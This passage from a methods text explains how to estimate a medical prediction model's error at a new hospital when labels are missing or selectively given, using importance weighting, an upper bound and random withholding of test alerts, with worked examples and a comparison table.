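Ulichney and Coston estimate the error itself, in a setting with two problems at once. A hospital has labels for only some of its patients, and it wants to know how its model would do at another hospital with a different mix of patients and no labels at all. Write L for the model's loss on a patient, s = 1 if the patient has a label, and π(x) for the chance of a label at the first hospital. Then

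$$\text{target error} = E_{\text{first hospital}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{first}}(x)}\cdot\frac{s}{\pi(x)}\cdot L\right]$$

The first fraction adjusts for the different mix of patients and the second for the missing labels.

For example, suppose 80% of the first hospital's 1,000 patients are young, compared with half of the new hospital's. The model has an error of 10% on young patients and 30% on old ones, so its error at the new hospital would be 20%. Doctors at the first hospital test half of the young patients and a tenth of the old ones, so 400 young patients and 20 old ones have labels.

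| Correction | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Mix of patients only | 13% |
| Missing labels only | 14% |
| Both | 20% |

The formula rests on four assumptions:

1. Among patients with the same recorded features, having a label is unrelated to the outcome.
2. Patients with the same features have the same probability of the outcome at both hospitals.
3. Every kind of patient at the first hospital has some chance of getting a label.
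4. No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the first.

The first two are selection on the features and covariate shift, and the last two together provide overlap.

In the example, each labelled old patient has a weight of 25, so a few unusual patients could change the estimate. Ulichney and Coston reduce this problem by first predicting the loss for each patient at the new hospital from the patient's features. They average those predictions, then use the weights only to correct the average for prediction errors seen among labelled patients. If the predicted loss for old patients were 20% instead of 30%, the uncorrected average would be 15%. Weighting the errors seen in the 20 labelled old patients would add back the missing 5 points. Small errors in the predictions and weights then matter mainly where they coincide, because their effects multiply.

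They tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. The model came from one hospital with a typical mix of patients, and the targets were three hospitals that differed in age or ethnicity. One experiment used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and the missing labels, so the true error was known. The combined correction had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Its advantage in overall error, which also includes random variation, was less clear. Correcting only for the mix of patients did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for missing labels did about as well at another. The results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

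A further experiment used real outcomes for four conditions, with labels only for patients whose doctors had ordered the relevant blood test. The methods sometimes gave very different estimates of error. For a marker of heart failure at two of the hospitals, the uncorrected estimate from labelled patients was much lower than the combined method's estimate. Nobody knows which was right, because the untested patients have no labels.

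The first assumption in that experiment is also doubtful, because doctors order heart tests based on symptoms and earlier results, while the features covered only demographics, admission details and the type of unit. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when the relation between features and outcome differed between hospitals. The combined method tolerated poor overlap much better.

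### An upper bound on the target error

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, need less information about the target but give a less exact answer. They assume that a hospital knows the full distribution of a few variables that affect selection, such as age and income, perhaps from a census. Call these u. For other variables v that affect selection, such as employment, it knows only the average and the variance in the target population. Its own biased records contain both. The bound is

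$$\text{target error} \le E\big[\,w(u)\,\phi\,\ell \mid s=1\,\big]$$

$$w(u)=\frac{p(u)}{p(u\mid s=1)}, \qquad \phi=\frac{\max_v\, p(x,y\mid u,v,s=1)}{p(x,y\mid u,s=1)}$$

Here ℓ is the loss, w is the usual importance weight for the known variables, and φ covers the worst case for the other variables. The hospital does not know how common each value of v is in the target, but an average over those values can't exceed the largest.

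Suppose 90% of the people of one age in the records are employed, and the model makes errors on 10% of the employed and 30% of the unemployed. The observed error is 12%. If all the errors concern one combination of features and outcome, φ is 2.5 for that combination and the bound is 30%, the error that would occur if everyone were unemployed. When errors occur in several combinations, each can have a different worst case, so the bound may exceed the error in any actual group.

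The bound holds only if there is overlap and u and v account for all the selection. Liu, Wang and Altman find candidates for v by looking for variables that must affect selection for weighted averages in the biased data to match the known averages in the target. This method worked reasonably well in simulations, but it can't find variables that are missing from the records.

A test of the bound used health records from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American research programme, after imposing selection based on factors such as income and insurance. The estimated bound was at or above the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases. The next best method, which weights people by the known selection variables, achieved 82%.

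That comparison is biased in favour of the bound, because the other methods try to estimate the error itself, and an accurate estimate will often be slightly too low. On average, they missed the true log loss by only 0.01, whereas the bound exceeded it by 0.06. Liu and colleagues had also picked the tasks because selection did substantial harm in them. The bound is useful to someone who would rather delay a good model than release a bad one, but another method is better for finding the most likely figure.

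A test with real selection used MIMIC-IV, the records of one American hospital, as the biased sample and All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, both data sets had the necessary variables, so the true error was known. The bound came close to that error, while the other methods did considerably worse. For deaths in hospital, the true error was unknown, so the bound could not be checked. All of Us enrols volunteers, so even the known errors are for a partly self-selected population.

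The bound can fall below the true error when selection is strong or the sample is small, because some kinds of case may be missing from the records by chance and the calculation leaves out their errors. One warning sign is a large design effect, which is the number of cases divided by the effective sample size. In simulated data sets of 1,000 cases, the design effect averaged 50 with weak selection and 69 with strong selection. With 100,000 cases, it averaged 1.4 and 3.8.

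### Labelling some cases at random

If unrecorded facts affect who gets a label, the surest solution is to randomly choose some of the cases that get labelled. Corbin and colleagues propose this for their software, which advises against laboratory tests with predictable results. When the software works well, fewer easy cases are labelled and mostly hard ones remain, so the observed AUC falls. In simulations with three models trained on Stanford hospital records, it fell by up to 20%, which could have led a hospital to scrap a good model by mistake.

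Under the proposal, the software withholds a random share of its alerts, say 5%. The doctor has already ordered the test, so it goes ahead and produces a label. Each such label gets a weight of 20, and labels from orders that would not have triggered an alert get a weight of 1. The analysis leaves out tests that doctors insisted on despite an alert, because their reasons may not be in the records. The selection probabilities are then known exactly, and the weighted AUC matched the true AUC on average in every simulated setting.

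Weighting the labels makes the estimate less precise. If half of 1,000 orders would trigger an alert and the software withholds 5% of those alerts, the hospital gets 25 labels with a weight of 20 and 500 with a weight of 1. Together they give an estimate about as precise as one from 95 randomly chosen labels. Withholding 20% of the alerts raises that number to about 333, but 100 patients then have a test that the software would have advised against.

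An unnecessary blood test does little harm compared with a bad loan or a missed diagnosis, so the method suits some decisions much better than others. It also measures the model only on tests that doctors order, so including patients whom no doctor thought to test would require testing some of them at random too.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it needs | What it reveals | What it misses |
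|---|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out or cross-validation | Selected labels | Accuracy on cases like the labelled ones | Losses on other cases, and sometimes which model is best |
| Paired samples at several bias strengths | Labels for the whole population and control over selection | The loss caused by an imposed bias, and how it grows | Whether real selection follows the same rule |
| Average accuracy of many models on both distributions | Labelled target cases | Whether better models also do better on the target overall | Subsets with the opposite trend |
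| Search for subsets with the opposite trend | Labelled target cases and hundreds or thousands of models | Cases on which better models tend to do worse | How large the decline is, and its cause |
| Worst-group accuracy | Labelled target cases from every known group | Harm concentrated in a recorded group | Harm in groups that nobody recorded or labelled |
| Relabelling target cases to rank models | Selected labels and the features of target cases | Which of two models is probably better | Actual accuracy, and shortcuts that work on the selected labels |
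| Correction for missing labels and a new population | Selected labels, and the features of all cases in both populations | An estimate of the target error | Selection on unrecorded facts, and changes in the relation between features and label |
| Upper bound on the error | Selected labels, full target data on some selection variables, and averages and variances for the rest | A cautious limit on the target error | The most likely error, and rare cases when selection is strong or the sample is small |
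| Random labelling of some cases | Power to let chance decide some labels | Accuracy on all cases that chance can reach, even if unrecorded facts affect the other labels | Cases outside the process, and precision when random labels are few |
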